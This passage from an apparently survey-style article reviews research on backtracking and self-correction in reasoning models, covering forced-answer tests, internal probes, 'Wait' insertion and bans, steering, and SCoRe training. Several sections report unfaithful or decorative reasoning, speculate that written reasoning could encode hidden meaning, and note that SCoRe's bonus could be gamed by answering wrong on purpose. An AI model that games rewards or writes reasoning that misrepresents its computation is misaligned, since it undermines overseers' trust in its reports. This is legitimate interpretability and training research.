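The model solved Rush Hour puzzles only about 75 times in 320,000 attempts, so nothing it wrote could have affected its accuracy there much. Yet these puzzles made up 83 percent of the attempts with a shift. If we leave them out, accuracy is 15.0 percent with a shift and 27.9 percent without. The ratio of the two accuracies falls from 6.4 to 1.9, but the gap only narrows from 13.9 to 12.9 percentage points.

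The remaining result is mostly about mathematics. On crosswords, attempts with a shift did better, but the adjusted difference could easily be due to chance. The raw advantage also came from the lower temperatures. At the highest temperature, attempts with a shift did 4.5 points worse.

The last column comes from a regression that compares attempts at the same problem, which removes more than half of the mathematics gap. The gap shrinks even more for Qwen2.5 7B, from 37.9 points to 8.3, while Llama 3.1 8B's falls from 17.6 to 5.3. Some of the shrinkage may come from the method, because the adjusted figure averages over all problems, including those the model nearly always or never solved. Even so, it is clear enough that models changed course more often on problems they were likely to get wrong anyway.

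d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1, and their published rates for it conflict. The main text puts shifts at 0.00 to 0.25 percent of its mathematics attempts, while a detailed table has 4.70 to 5.17 percent. The table is more credible. It lists 188, 207, 204 and 194 shifts at the four main temperatures, with 4,000 attempts at each. That makes 793 in 16,000, or 4.96 percent, which is exactly the pooled rate in a separate summary. The lower range may be left over from an earlier analysis.

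At those four temperatures, DeepSeek-R1 got 20 percent of answers with a shift right and 54 percent of those without. Its overall accuracy of about 53 percent is strangely low, given that the best models exceed 95 percent on the same test, according to Kang and colleagues. If the 750-token limit applied, the model had little room to recover from a wrong start, and these figures may reflect being forced to stop early more than its normal performance.

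There is a stricter definition of success in the same study. Researchers often call a sudden useful change of course an "aha moment", and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro say that a saved copy k of a model has one on a given problem if:

1. every earlier copy solved the problem in less than a share δ₁ of its attempts;
2. every earlier copy changed course in less than a share δ₂ of its attempts;
3. P(right | shift) − P(right) > δ₃ for copy k.

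They normally set all three thresholds at one-eighth. With eight attempts per problem, one good attempt can be enough to count as an aha moment. In one of their examples, only one attempt in eight contained a shift, and it was also the only one to succeed, which gives a gain of 87.5 points. Even so, when they searched for the best thresholds, they found aha moments in at most 0.57 percent of the mathematics cases. Shifts also didn't become reliably more useful as training went on.

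### Why difficulty distorts the comparison

Hard problems cause errors, and they also give a model more reasons to backtrack. This can make backtracking look harmful even if it does nothing. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of easy problems and 20 percent of hard ones, and that backtracking has no effect on either. It backtracks in 10 percent of easy attempts and 60 percent of hard ones. With 100 attempts of each kind, the results are:

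- With backtracking: 9 of 10 easy attempts and 12 of 60 hard ones succeed, or 30 percent overall.
- Without backtracking: 81 of 90 easy attempts and 8 of 40 hard ones succeed, or 68 percent overall.

If backtracking raised success on hard problems from 20 to 30 percent, attempts with backtracking would succeed 39 percent of the time, which still looks much worse than 68 percent.

Comparing attempts at the same problem deals with only part of this. One attempt at the primes question may list 27 by bad luck while another never does. Only the first has a mistake to backtrack from, and if the model repairs such mistakes half the time, the attempts with backtracking will still do worse on average. They should be compared with attempts that made the same mistake and carried on, but these are seldom identifiable from records of finished attempts. So the 8-point gap that remains in mathematics could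 mean that changing course hurts, or that models change course when they are already likely to fail. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments that alter the reasoning text.

### A second pass for every attempt

One of d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's experiments avoids this problem. They reran the models on the same problems with an added one-sentence instruction to reconsider and think step by step. The main model's accuracy rose by 8.41 points in mathematics (from 32.2 to 40.6 percent), 0.45 points in crosswords and 0.01 points in Rush Hour.

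This evidence is different because the researchers decided when the model would reconsider. They added the extra sentence to attempts at easy and hard problems alike, whether or not the first attempt had run into trouble, so difficulty cannot explain the gain. But the experiment measures the effect of a prompted second pass, like the checks that Huang and colleagues studied, and not of backtracking that a model starts by itself. As with other prompted checks, a fair test would compare it with a second run without the extra sentence.

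The gain might not carry over to a better model. In mathematics, the second pass corrected 50,574 answers and spoiled 23,500. Given the starting accuracy, it corrected 23.3 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled 22.8 percent of the right ones. The model gained because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started above 51 percent accuracy would have become less accurate.

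Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 44.2 to 40.0 percent, because it corrected 22 percent of its wrong answers but made 37 percent of its right answers wrong. Qwen2.5 7B started at a higher accuracy of 55 percent and gained 6 points, because it made only 17 percent of its right answers wrong.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro suggest that reconsidering works best when a model is uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for each token is

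H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of each possible next token v. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In the most uncertain fifth of the main model's mathematics attempts, the second pass added 15.4 points, compared with 5.8 points in the rest. However, the uncertain attempts were right only 20 percent of the time at first, against 36 percent for the others, so they had more errors to correct. Once the researchers accounted for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, entropy hardly predicted success on the second pass. A smaller test with three other wordings did find a strong link, so the question is open.

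### Early repairs and late clusters

A count of backtracks does not distinguish a quick repair near the start of a solution from a fifth change of plan near the end. Rezazadeh and Davoodi looked at where backtracking occurs. They ran Qwen3-8B 100 times on each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The same model, with reasoning turned off, then rated its confidence that each line backtracked.

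They treat this confidence as a measure of severity. Confidence and severity are not the same, though lines with high scores did more often reject earlier work outright. No human labels were available to check the scores. The table shows results for the 2024 problems, using a middle range of thresholds. A cluster is two or more backtracks, each starting within 500 words of the one before.

| Measure | Right answers | Wrong answers |
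|---|---|---|
| Chains with at least one backtrack | 93–96% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Median position of the first backtrack | About 2,000 words | About 3,000 words |
| Chance that a line in the last twentieth backtracks | 4–5% | 21–25% |
| Average number of clusters | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 |

Nearly every successful attempt contains backtracking, and it tends to start sooner than in failed attempts, so an early backtrack is not a sign of failure. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also built a filter that discards attempts based on their backtracking so far. After 2,000 words, it discarded 22 percent of the 2024 attempts, and accuracy among the rest was 73.5 percent, compared with 73.2 percent without a filter. At that stage, the pattern of backtracking was almost useless for predicting which attempts would fail.

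Late backtracking is more informative, but the number of clusters is poor evidence of this. Wrong attempts had more clusters mainly because they were longer, with a median of 14,898 words against 5,752 for right attempts. Dividing the average number of clusters by these medians gives roughly 0.32 clusters per 1,000 words for wrong attempts and 0.33 for right ones.

The comparison of final sections is stronger because it covers the same fraction of every attempt. Even here, success may cause the lack of backtracking. A model that has found and confirmed an answer can spend its last few hundred words writing it up, while a model that is still stuck has to keep trying other approaches.

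The averages also pool all the problems in each year, so they don't hold difficulty fixed. With 100 attempts at each problem, a better test would be to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Rezazadeh and Davoodi still found more clusters in wrong attempts in 11 further combinations of model and test. The difference was small on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Qwen3-8B averaged 0.77 clusters in right attempts and 1.05 in wrong ones.

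Clustering is not clearly better than length as a practical signal for filtering attempts. Keeping only attempts of up to 10,000 words raised accuracy on the 2024 problems to 82.9 percent, while a filter based on clusters reached 77.8 percent and discarded more attempts. The cluster filter did better than a stricter limit of 8,000 words, which discarded too many good solutions.

### Checking after the first answer

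Much of what reasoning models write comes after they have reached an answer. Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. They used a model to extract the candidate answers from each chain, and defined a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. Human reviewers approved 94 percent of a sample of 426 extracted answers.

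More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2 percent. The text after the first answer used 16.8 to 47.8 percent of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2 percent is a share of all reflections, including those on answers that were already right, so it doesn't show what share of their mistakes the models fixed. Most first answers on the easier tests were right, and a model that repeats a right answer five times adds five confirmations to the total. The gain of up to 3.5 points is a better measure of what reflection achieved, and it already subtracts any right answers that the models changed to wrong ones.

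The study also found that models reached their first answer later on harder problems and reflected less afterward than on easy ones. This complicates the idea that models backtrack because problems are hard. Difficulty may lead to more backtracking before the first answer and less rechecking after it. A study that counts every "wait" would not distinguish between the two.

If late reflections rarely change anything, a developer could cut them. Kang and colleagues stopped the reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared, which reduced token use by 24.5 percent and accuracy by up to 2.9 percent. That loss is close to the accuracy gained from reflection, so the extra checking was inefficient but not useless. They also found that training on text with more reflections mainly improved models' first answers, not their ability to correct wrong ones.

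### Better ideas that models drop

A model can also find a better answer and then abandon it, which we would miss if we compared only final answers. Guo and colleagues looked for this in 400 rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase with pictures and arranged letters. In one, the letters M and A sit inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash first considered "man-in-the-moon", then wrote "No, let us sound it out carefully" and reached "Maine", from "M-A-in-E".

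Guo and colleagues scored the reasoning before and after each revision by averaging three numbers between 0 and 1: whether the model's preferred answer is right, how much of the necessary evidence it has used, and how well the evidence fits the answer. For the Maine puzzle, the score rose from (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33 to 1. The model then kept its new answer, so the revision counts as functional. If it had returned to "man-in-the-moon", they would have recorded a missed improvement.

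Missed improvements were common, though models varied widely. GPT-5.5 dropped 3 of the 39 better states it reached (7.7 percent), while ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 653 of 1,084 (60.2 percent). A better state isn't always a right answer, since a model can make better use of the clues and still be wrong. The scorers also knew the solution, but a model that mentions "Maine" in a list of ten guesses has found the answer only in a weak sense. Very long reasoning, like Doubao's, offers many chances for that.

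Depending on the model, 33 to 67 percent of the chains of thought that explicitly identified a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards.

Every model's final answers were more accurate than its first ones, by 0.6 to 11.4 points, but the gain was statistically significant for only four of the 11 models. Adding up the published counts for all the models, 115 of 1,560 wrong first answers were corrected (a recovery rate of 7.4 percent), and 33 of 744 right ones were changed to wrong ones (a harm rate of 4.4 percent). Qwen 3.8 Max made the most corrections, fixing 23 of 101 wrong answers, but it also changed 6 of 101 right answers to wrong ones. The counts include only puzzles where the scorers could identify a first answer.

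Some of this text may also not have been a chain of thought in the usual sense. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and some other models with their built-in reasoning switched off, and asked them to write out their steps in a field of the reply. GPT-5.5 averaged only 154 characters per puzzle, which leaves little room to backtrack. It missed few improvements in this setting, but that may not hold when it reasons at length.

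To find out why models stick with wrong answers, Guo and colleagues had two Qwen models continue from points where they had identified a conflict but still favoured a wrong answer. Each model continued either with its earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle and a short statement of the evidence and the conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus kept the wrong answer in 34 of 60 cases with its earlier reasoning and in 15 of 60 without it. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the figures were 21 of 44 and 4 of 44.

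The earlier text seems to have made the models stick with their first idea. But removing it helped them find the right answer only slightly more often, in 11 cases instead of 6 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 7 instead of 5 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Removing it also led to more errors when the earlier answer had been right. When Qwen 3.7 Plus made three fresh attempts at each of the 60 puzzles, at least one attempt was right for 16 puzzles, and the model chose the right answer for 10 of those.

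## Tests of whether written backtracking affects the answer

A finished chain of thought doesn't show what the model would have answered without the backtracking, so researchers intervene and check whether the answer changes. They cut the reasoning short, change or replace part of it, insert a word, or alter the model's internal activity.

Suppose a model has written, while counting primes, "23, 27, 29, 31, 37, so five. Wait, 27 is 3 times 9, so it's four." In a procedure called forced answering, an experimenter deletes everything from "Wait" onwards, adds the marker that ends the reasoning and the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and reads what the model writes next. If the model writes "five" without the correction and "four" with it, the correction changed the answer. If it writes "four" both times, it could already reach the right total without the correction.

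Forced answering gives the model no more room to reason, so the test can miss a sentence that affects the answer through the reasoning that follows it. "Wait, let me check 27" contains no answer, but it may lead the model to divide by 3. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures such effects by letting the model continue from either the original sentence or one with a different meaning, then comparing the final answers across 100 continuations. The most influential sentences were typically those that made a plan or backtracked. This is good evidence that written backtracking can affect the answer, but it doesn't show that most backtracking does.

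### The point where the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of a chain of thought. They used three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B) on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. At each cut i they recorded the model's answer and its confidence p_i, the probability of its top choice. They then set a threshold halfway between its confidence with no reasoning, p₀, and with all of it, p_n:

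τ = p₀ + ½ (p_n − p₀)

Below the threshold, the model has no real guess. Above it, the model's guess is a "mid-guess" if it differs from the eventual answer and a final guess if it matches. The commitment boundary is the sentence that produces the largest rise in confidence, p_i − p_{i−1}. "Commitment" here means only that the answer has settled and doesn't imply that the model is answerable to anyone.

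The rise was usually abrupt. In 3,119 chains from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning in Gemma and 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b. After it, the models often hedged and rechecked, but their forced answers hardly changed.

Part of this result is true almost by definition, because every chain of thought has a last point at which the answer changed, and no backtracking after that point can have changed it. The real findings are how early that point comes and how sudden the change is. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that a later check was useless, since the check could have caught an error if there had been one. To test whether a check works, an experimenter has to introduce an error for it to find.

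Scalena and colleagues also corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers up to the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when they changed 20 percent of the numbers after it. At 50 percent corruption, the model kept its answer in 27 and 72 percent of runs, respectively.

This comparison is biased toward their conclusion because the two conditions differed in more than where the text was corrupted. When the early text was corrupted, the model had no later text to correct it, but when the late text was corrupted, it still had all its sound early reasoning. Heavy corruption after the boundary still changed the answer in 28 percent of runs, so the model was processing that text. Scalena and colleagues warn that later reasoning may have uses their method can't detect.

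The study found real revision before the boundary. Many chains contained one or more intermediate answers, with an average probability of 0.69, that the model later replaced. These chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. The study may undercount such revisions because it discarded chains where an intermediate answer began with the same token as the final one. It also left out problems that the model could solve without reasoning.

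A model can also reach the right answer and then lose it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore records both when a model can first give the right answer and when its answer stays right at every later cut. If the model backtracks between those two points, it could be losing the answer or recovering it.

### Whether the words follow a change inside the model

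In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined forced answering with probes that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to general-knowledge questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent throughout. In one of these responses, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

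Backtracks, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0 percent of the steps in these confident responses and 4.5 percent in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such passages usually reflect real uncertainty, and write in their abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts. The difference in rates, a little over twofold, is too small to support "almost exclusively". The rates suggest that uncertainty makes backtracking more likely, but that models also backtrack when their answer is not in doubt.

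The timing of written reconsiderations relative to shifts in the probe's prediction was inconsistent. On the general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote reconsiderations about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift as at other times, as though it had already changed its answer before writing about it. For GPT-OSS 120B, the reconsiderations tended to come before the shift. These patterns changed substantially when Boppana and colleagues adjusted the number of steps or the size of shift they counted, so the results don't establish which generally comes first. In one clear case, the probe predicted an answer that was right for Python 2, an old version of the programming language. The model then identified the question as being about Python 3, and its written answer and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

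### Checks that the model ignores

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced errors by changing numbers in the model's earlier reasoning, left a correct self-check in place and forced the model to answer. The model sometimes followed the check and answered correctly, and sometimes gave the wrong answer despite the check.

Each reasoning step gets a score based on the probability that the model gives its original final answer. This probability is measured under all four combinations of keeping or altering the earlier steps and keeping or altering the step itself.

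- Need = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)
- Sufficiency = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)
- Score = ½ (|need| + |sufficiency|)

For example, suppose a step states "27 is 3 times 9, so four", with invented probabilities. If altering the step lowers the chance of "four" from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier text is sound, its need is 0.02. If altering it lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.10 when the earlier text is damaged, its sufficiency is 0.50. The score is the average of the two, 0.26. The model hardly needed the step with the earlier text intact, but would have used it if that text had been damaged.

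Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics, nearly 60 percent of steps in Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35 percent in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. A step can also score low because another step serves the same purpose, so they removed many steps at once. Accuracy largely held when they deleted the lowest-scoring half, but fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps.

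They found that later steps tended to score higher, which seems to contradict the commitment boundary. The two studies may be measuring different things. If the model has already settled on "four", cutting a late sentence that restates it changes nothing. But if an experimenter has corrupted everything before that sentence, the sentence may be enough to produce the right answer.

The scoring method alters steps by shifting their numbers slightly. This is a good test of a calculation but would leave a backtracking phrase such as "wait, that can't be right" unchanged, so the study is better evidence about the content of checks than about the words that introduce them.

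Zhao and colleagues also changed whether a model used a step. They took the average difference in internal activity between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it at the tokens of correct self-checks that the model had ignored. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51 percent of those cases. The correction was already in the text, so a model can write a correction without using it.

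### Adding and banning "Wait"

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions and used software to make it reconsider its answers. Whenever the model tried to stop reasoning, the software could block the end marker and insert "Wait". In their example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry". After the inserted "Wait", it reread the question and counted three. Its response described the initial answer as "incorrect due to a quick reading of the word", without mentioning that software had prompted the second count.

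Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the marker that ends the model's reasoning. As with the prompted second pass in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's study, the experimenters decided that the model should look again. Accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 50 to 57 percent, or from 15 problems to 17. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared several words added in place of the end marker, blocking it twice for each word.

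| What the software did | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Blocked the end marker, added nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Added "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Added "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Added "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The model solved one more AIME problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm". Accuracy levelled off after six insertions, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that s1's performance rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. It attributes most or all of the apparent link between longer reasoning and accuracy to the runs in which researchers had cut the reasoning short.

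Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, made it almost impossible for a model to choose "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and similar words. On AIME 2025, the ban shortened QwQ-32B's reasoning by 31 percent, and its accuracy went from 66.7 to 68.0 percent. Trying to make the model skip reasoning altogether cut its accuracy to 40 percent. The ban lowered accuracy on some visual problems, where one model fell from 34.8 to 27.5 percent.

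The models kept backtracking, so these results don't show that backtracking is useless. With the words banned, one model still noticed that a solution to its equation was invalid and discarded it.

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ban by suppressing the words most associated with wrong answers in each model. Average accuracy fell from 81.0 to 77.3 percent in a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 74.7 to 70.1 percent in QwQ-32B. But QwQ's list was "This", "If", "In", "The" and "Alternatively", without "Wait", and DeepSeek's included "In" and "If". Banning such common words could harm a model's reasoning whether or not it needed to backtrack.

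More usefully, Hwang and colleagues tracked the probability of the right answer through each successful chain and found the point where it jumped. A "wait" before the jump tended to introduce a new consideration, while one after it tended to introduce a double-check. Before the jump, s1.1, a version of s1 trained on 1,000 examples, wrote "wait" more often than the distilled DeepSeek model, but the DeepSeek model's "wait" was about four times as likely to precede a large rise in the probability of the right answer. They describe these findings as correlations.

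### What sets off a backtrack

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked inside an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model for what triggers backtracking. DeepSeek made the model by further training Llama 3.1 8B, the base model. They ran both models on the same reasoning text and recorded their internal activity shortly before each backtrack. To calculate a steering direction, they subtracted the overall average activity from the average shortly before backtracks, much as Yang and Jia had done.

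The best position was 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. Adding the direction to the reasoning model's activity made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A direction calculated only from the base model's activity worked about as well, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. Training therefore seems to have taught the reasoning model a new response to something the base model already represented.

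Ward and colleagues don't know what that something is. The direction from the base model probably represents something more abstract than the word "Wait", because it does not simply raise that word's probability. It could be a sign of doubt or error, but it was also active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. They conclude that they found only part of the trigger. Random noise also produced some extra "waits", which suggests that a disturbance unrelated to any mistake can trigger backtracking.

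Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, searched the same model for components that made "wait" more or less likely. Depending on which component they strengthened, the model started again, expressed uncertainty, recalled irrelevant facts or wrapped up its reasoning. They tested four components on 100 mathematics problems, on which the model's original accuracy was 81 percent. Accuracy was between 79 and 84 percent with three of the components and 61 percent with the fourth, and all four made the reasoning longer. Making the model reconsider more did not reliably correct more errors. Similarly, Yang and Jia's steering made models retract right answers as well as wrong ones.

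*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, inserting a single "wait" made further ones about 100 times more probable. Some of the repeated rechecking in a long chain of thought may therefore come from the model continuing the style of the earlier text rather than from new doubt.

### Revision without words

A model can also change its answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same group of layers many times before it produces a token. Its developers trained it to work with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can see what answer it would give if it stopped after any given pass.

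Cui and Ye gave the model 260 four-option questions and tracked its leading answer over 30 passes, repeating each question with the options in 25 different orders. They counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three consecutive passes and another later led for at least three and became the final answer. When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first spread its probability across the options, then favoured "fish", and finally changed to "echinoderm".

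The model backtracked in 32 percent of cases, and its new answer was right in 52 percent of those backtracks. In 72 percent of backtracks, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the wording of the question, compared with about a third expected by chance among three wrong options. Cui and Ye's breakdown of abandoned options includes only wrong ones, so it doesn't show how often the model gave up a right answer.

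Cui and Ye also report that accuracy was 34 percent higher in cases with a backtrack. This is probably a relative difference. If 52 percent of backtracks ended on the right answer, a gap of 34 percentage points would put the other cases at 18 percent, worse than guessing, while a relative gap would put them at about 39 percent. They say the model is more accurate because it revises. The extra passes did correct it where it moved from a wrong answer to the right one, since stopping earlier would have produced the wrong answer. But the overall gap could also arise because the model backtracks on different kinds of questions from those it answers without backtracking.

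The study covers one small model and multiple-choice questions, but it shows that a model can revise an answer it hasn't written. Huginn abandoned "fish" without having written the word anywhere.

Most language models can't loop in this way and depend more on what they write. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare such a model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The person may give the words private meanings, and Levy and colleagues suggest that a model's "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise be code for something else. This argument is about what is possible and isn't evidence that models do it, but it explains how a written correction can be essential to a calculation without accurately describing it.

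### Judging a single backtrack

Together, the experiments support three descriptions of a written revision. It can contribute to the computation, so that the model would have answered differently without it. It can report a change that has already happened inside the model. Or it can do neither, as when a model writes a correct check and ignores it, or keeps rechecking an answer that was never in doubt. Nobody has measured how common each is across models, and a reader can't tell them apart from the wording alone.

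To test a single passage, an experimenter could force the model to answer just before the passage and again just after it, then replace the passage with a neutral sentence and let the model continue. The table shows what to expect if the passage is "Wait, 27 is 3 times 9, so it's four".

| Test | Carries the computation | Reports an earlier change | Written but ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer forced just before the passage | Mostly five | Mostly four | Mostly five |
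| Answer forced just after it | Mostly four | Mostly four | Mostly five |
| Final answer when a neutral sentence replaces it | Mostly five | Mostly four | Mostly five |

Each test needs many repetitions because a model's answers vary. If 80 of 100 continuations reach the answer four with the passage and 30 of 100 do without it, the passage makes four more likely but is not necessary. A passage may also both report a change and make the model less likely to return to five.

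If the model says "five" before the passage, "four" after it, and still reaches "four" when the passage is replaced, the correction worked but wasn't necessary, because the model would have found the mistake another way. If a check leaves a right answer unchanged, the experimenter should plant an error, as Zhao and colleagues did, to see whether the check catches it.

An answer of "four" just before the passage is also ambiguous. The model may have dropped 27 already, or it may have worked out the total only when the experimenter demanded an answer. A probe could show whether the internal prediction had changed before that demand. Steering could then reverse the change while leaving the words in place, to test whether it affects the answer. These tests require access to a model's internal activity. Even the simpler tests require the full reasoning text and a way to edit it, which the developers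 of most commercial models don't give outsiders.

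## Training models to correct themselves

Most of the experiments so far tested finished models, but developers can also train a model to revise its work. A natural method is to have the model imitate examples of wrong answers followed by corrections.

### Why imitating corrections tends to fail

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to train Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers. They tested the model on 500 competition problems from the MATH collection. After each solution, right or wrong, they told the model that there might be an error and that it should correct any it found. Without this training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6 percent on the first attempt to 41.4 percent on the second.

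They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different sets of examples, all built from the model's own answers to other problems. The last two columns of the table are shares of all problems, not recovery and harm rates.

| Examples the model imitated | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
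| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

When the model was trained to imitate only its own successful corrections, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than before. Training on wrong answers paired with right ones reduced these errors but barely increased the number of wrong answers it corrected. Adding examples in which both attempts were right to either training set taught the model to leave more of its answers unchanged. In the last row, the second attempt changed no answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The model learns to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it with few or no edits, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse.

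Imitation also teaches a model to fix errors other than the ones it now makes. During training on the paired answers, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its new ones. For example, a model trained on lists of primes that wrongly include 27 may learn to remove 27 reliably, but that won't help if its own lists now leave out 37.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found the same problem with artificial errors. They inserted mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them, without training the models to write the mistakes. Performance barely improved, even on simple tasks and even when the inserted errors covered the models' real ones well. Sometimes a model caught its own error and then repeated it. This is a reason to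 be cautious about Tsui's finding that fine-tuning on text from reasoning models shrank the blind spot, because he measured the blind spot with inserted errors.

### Rewarding improvement between attempts

Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because the model trains on its current mistakes, but it didn't prevent behaviour collapse. When Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct second attempts, accuracy rose on both attempts and the model soon stopped changing its answers. A model can earn the same reward by learning to revise or by answering well at first and repeating that answer.

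Their method, SCoRe, makes revising the easier way to earn reward. It has two stages:

1. The model makes both attempts and earns a reward if the second is right. A penalty grows as its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. Since the model can do little to improve its first answers, it has to learn to improve on them.
2. The penalty on first attempts becomes much weaker, and both attempts earn a reward, r₁ and r₂, worth 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second attempt also earns a bonus of α × (r₂ − r₁), where α is a positive number, ideally above 1.

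With α set to 2 for illustration, and leaving out the penalties for drift, the second stage pays as follows:

| First attempt | Second attempt | r₁ + r₂ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

A model could exploit these totals by getting the first answer wrong on purpose and collecting the bonus for fixing it. There is no sign that this happened in mathematics, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0 percent whether or not Kumar and colleagues used the bonus.

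After both stages, the check raised accuracy from 60.0 to 64.4 percent. Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, which is the difference between the original model's loss of 11.2 points and the trained model's gain of 4.4. Nearly all of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Across the 500 problems, these changes fell from 79 to 7, while corrections of wrong answers rose only from 23 to 29. The break-even accuracy, above which checking does more harm than good, rose from about 24 to 86 percent.

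In programming, by contrast, Gemini 1.0 Pro, trained in the same way, learned to fix more of its mistakes. It corrected a wrong answer on 15.2 percent of the tasks in a standard coding test, up from 7.9 percent, and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 3.0 percent, down from 4.9 percent.

Kumar and colleagues also compared revising solutions with generating more independent ones, using the same computing power. With 32 solutions per mathematics problem, a majority vote among independent attempts added 7.4 points. Using half of the 32 for first attempts and half for corrections of them added 10.5 points.

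SCoRe is now mainly of historical interest. It used 2024 models and one round of revision. The model was always told to check its first answer before making a second attempt, so SCoRe didn't train it to retract anything unasked. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* describes two successors: S²R, which trains verification and correction separately, and ReVISE, which trains a model to verify its own output. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, lists several more, which often use rewards from an answer checker or another model acting as judge.

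*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) moves closer to unprompted correction. In a single response, the model writes an answer, a special token that opens the correction, and a second answer. When training rewards only the outcome, models seldom go from wrong to right within one response, so there are few successful corrections to reinforce.

### The "aha moment" and where "wait" came from

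DeepSeek nevertheless got a great deal of backtracking from a model that it had rewarded only for right answers and correct use of the tags. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question, and software scored them. As *DeepSeek-R1* sets out, the training compares each attempt's score rᵢ with the rest of its group:

advantage = (rᵢ − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

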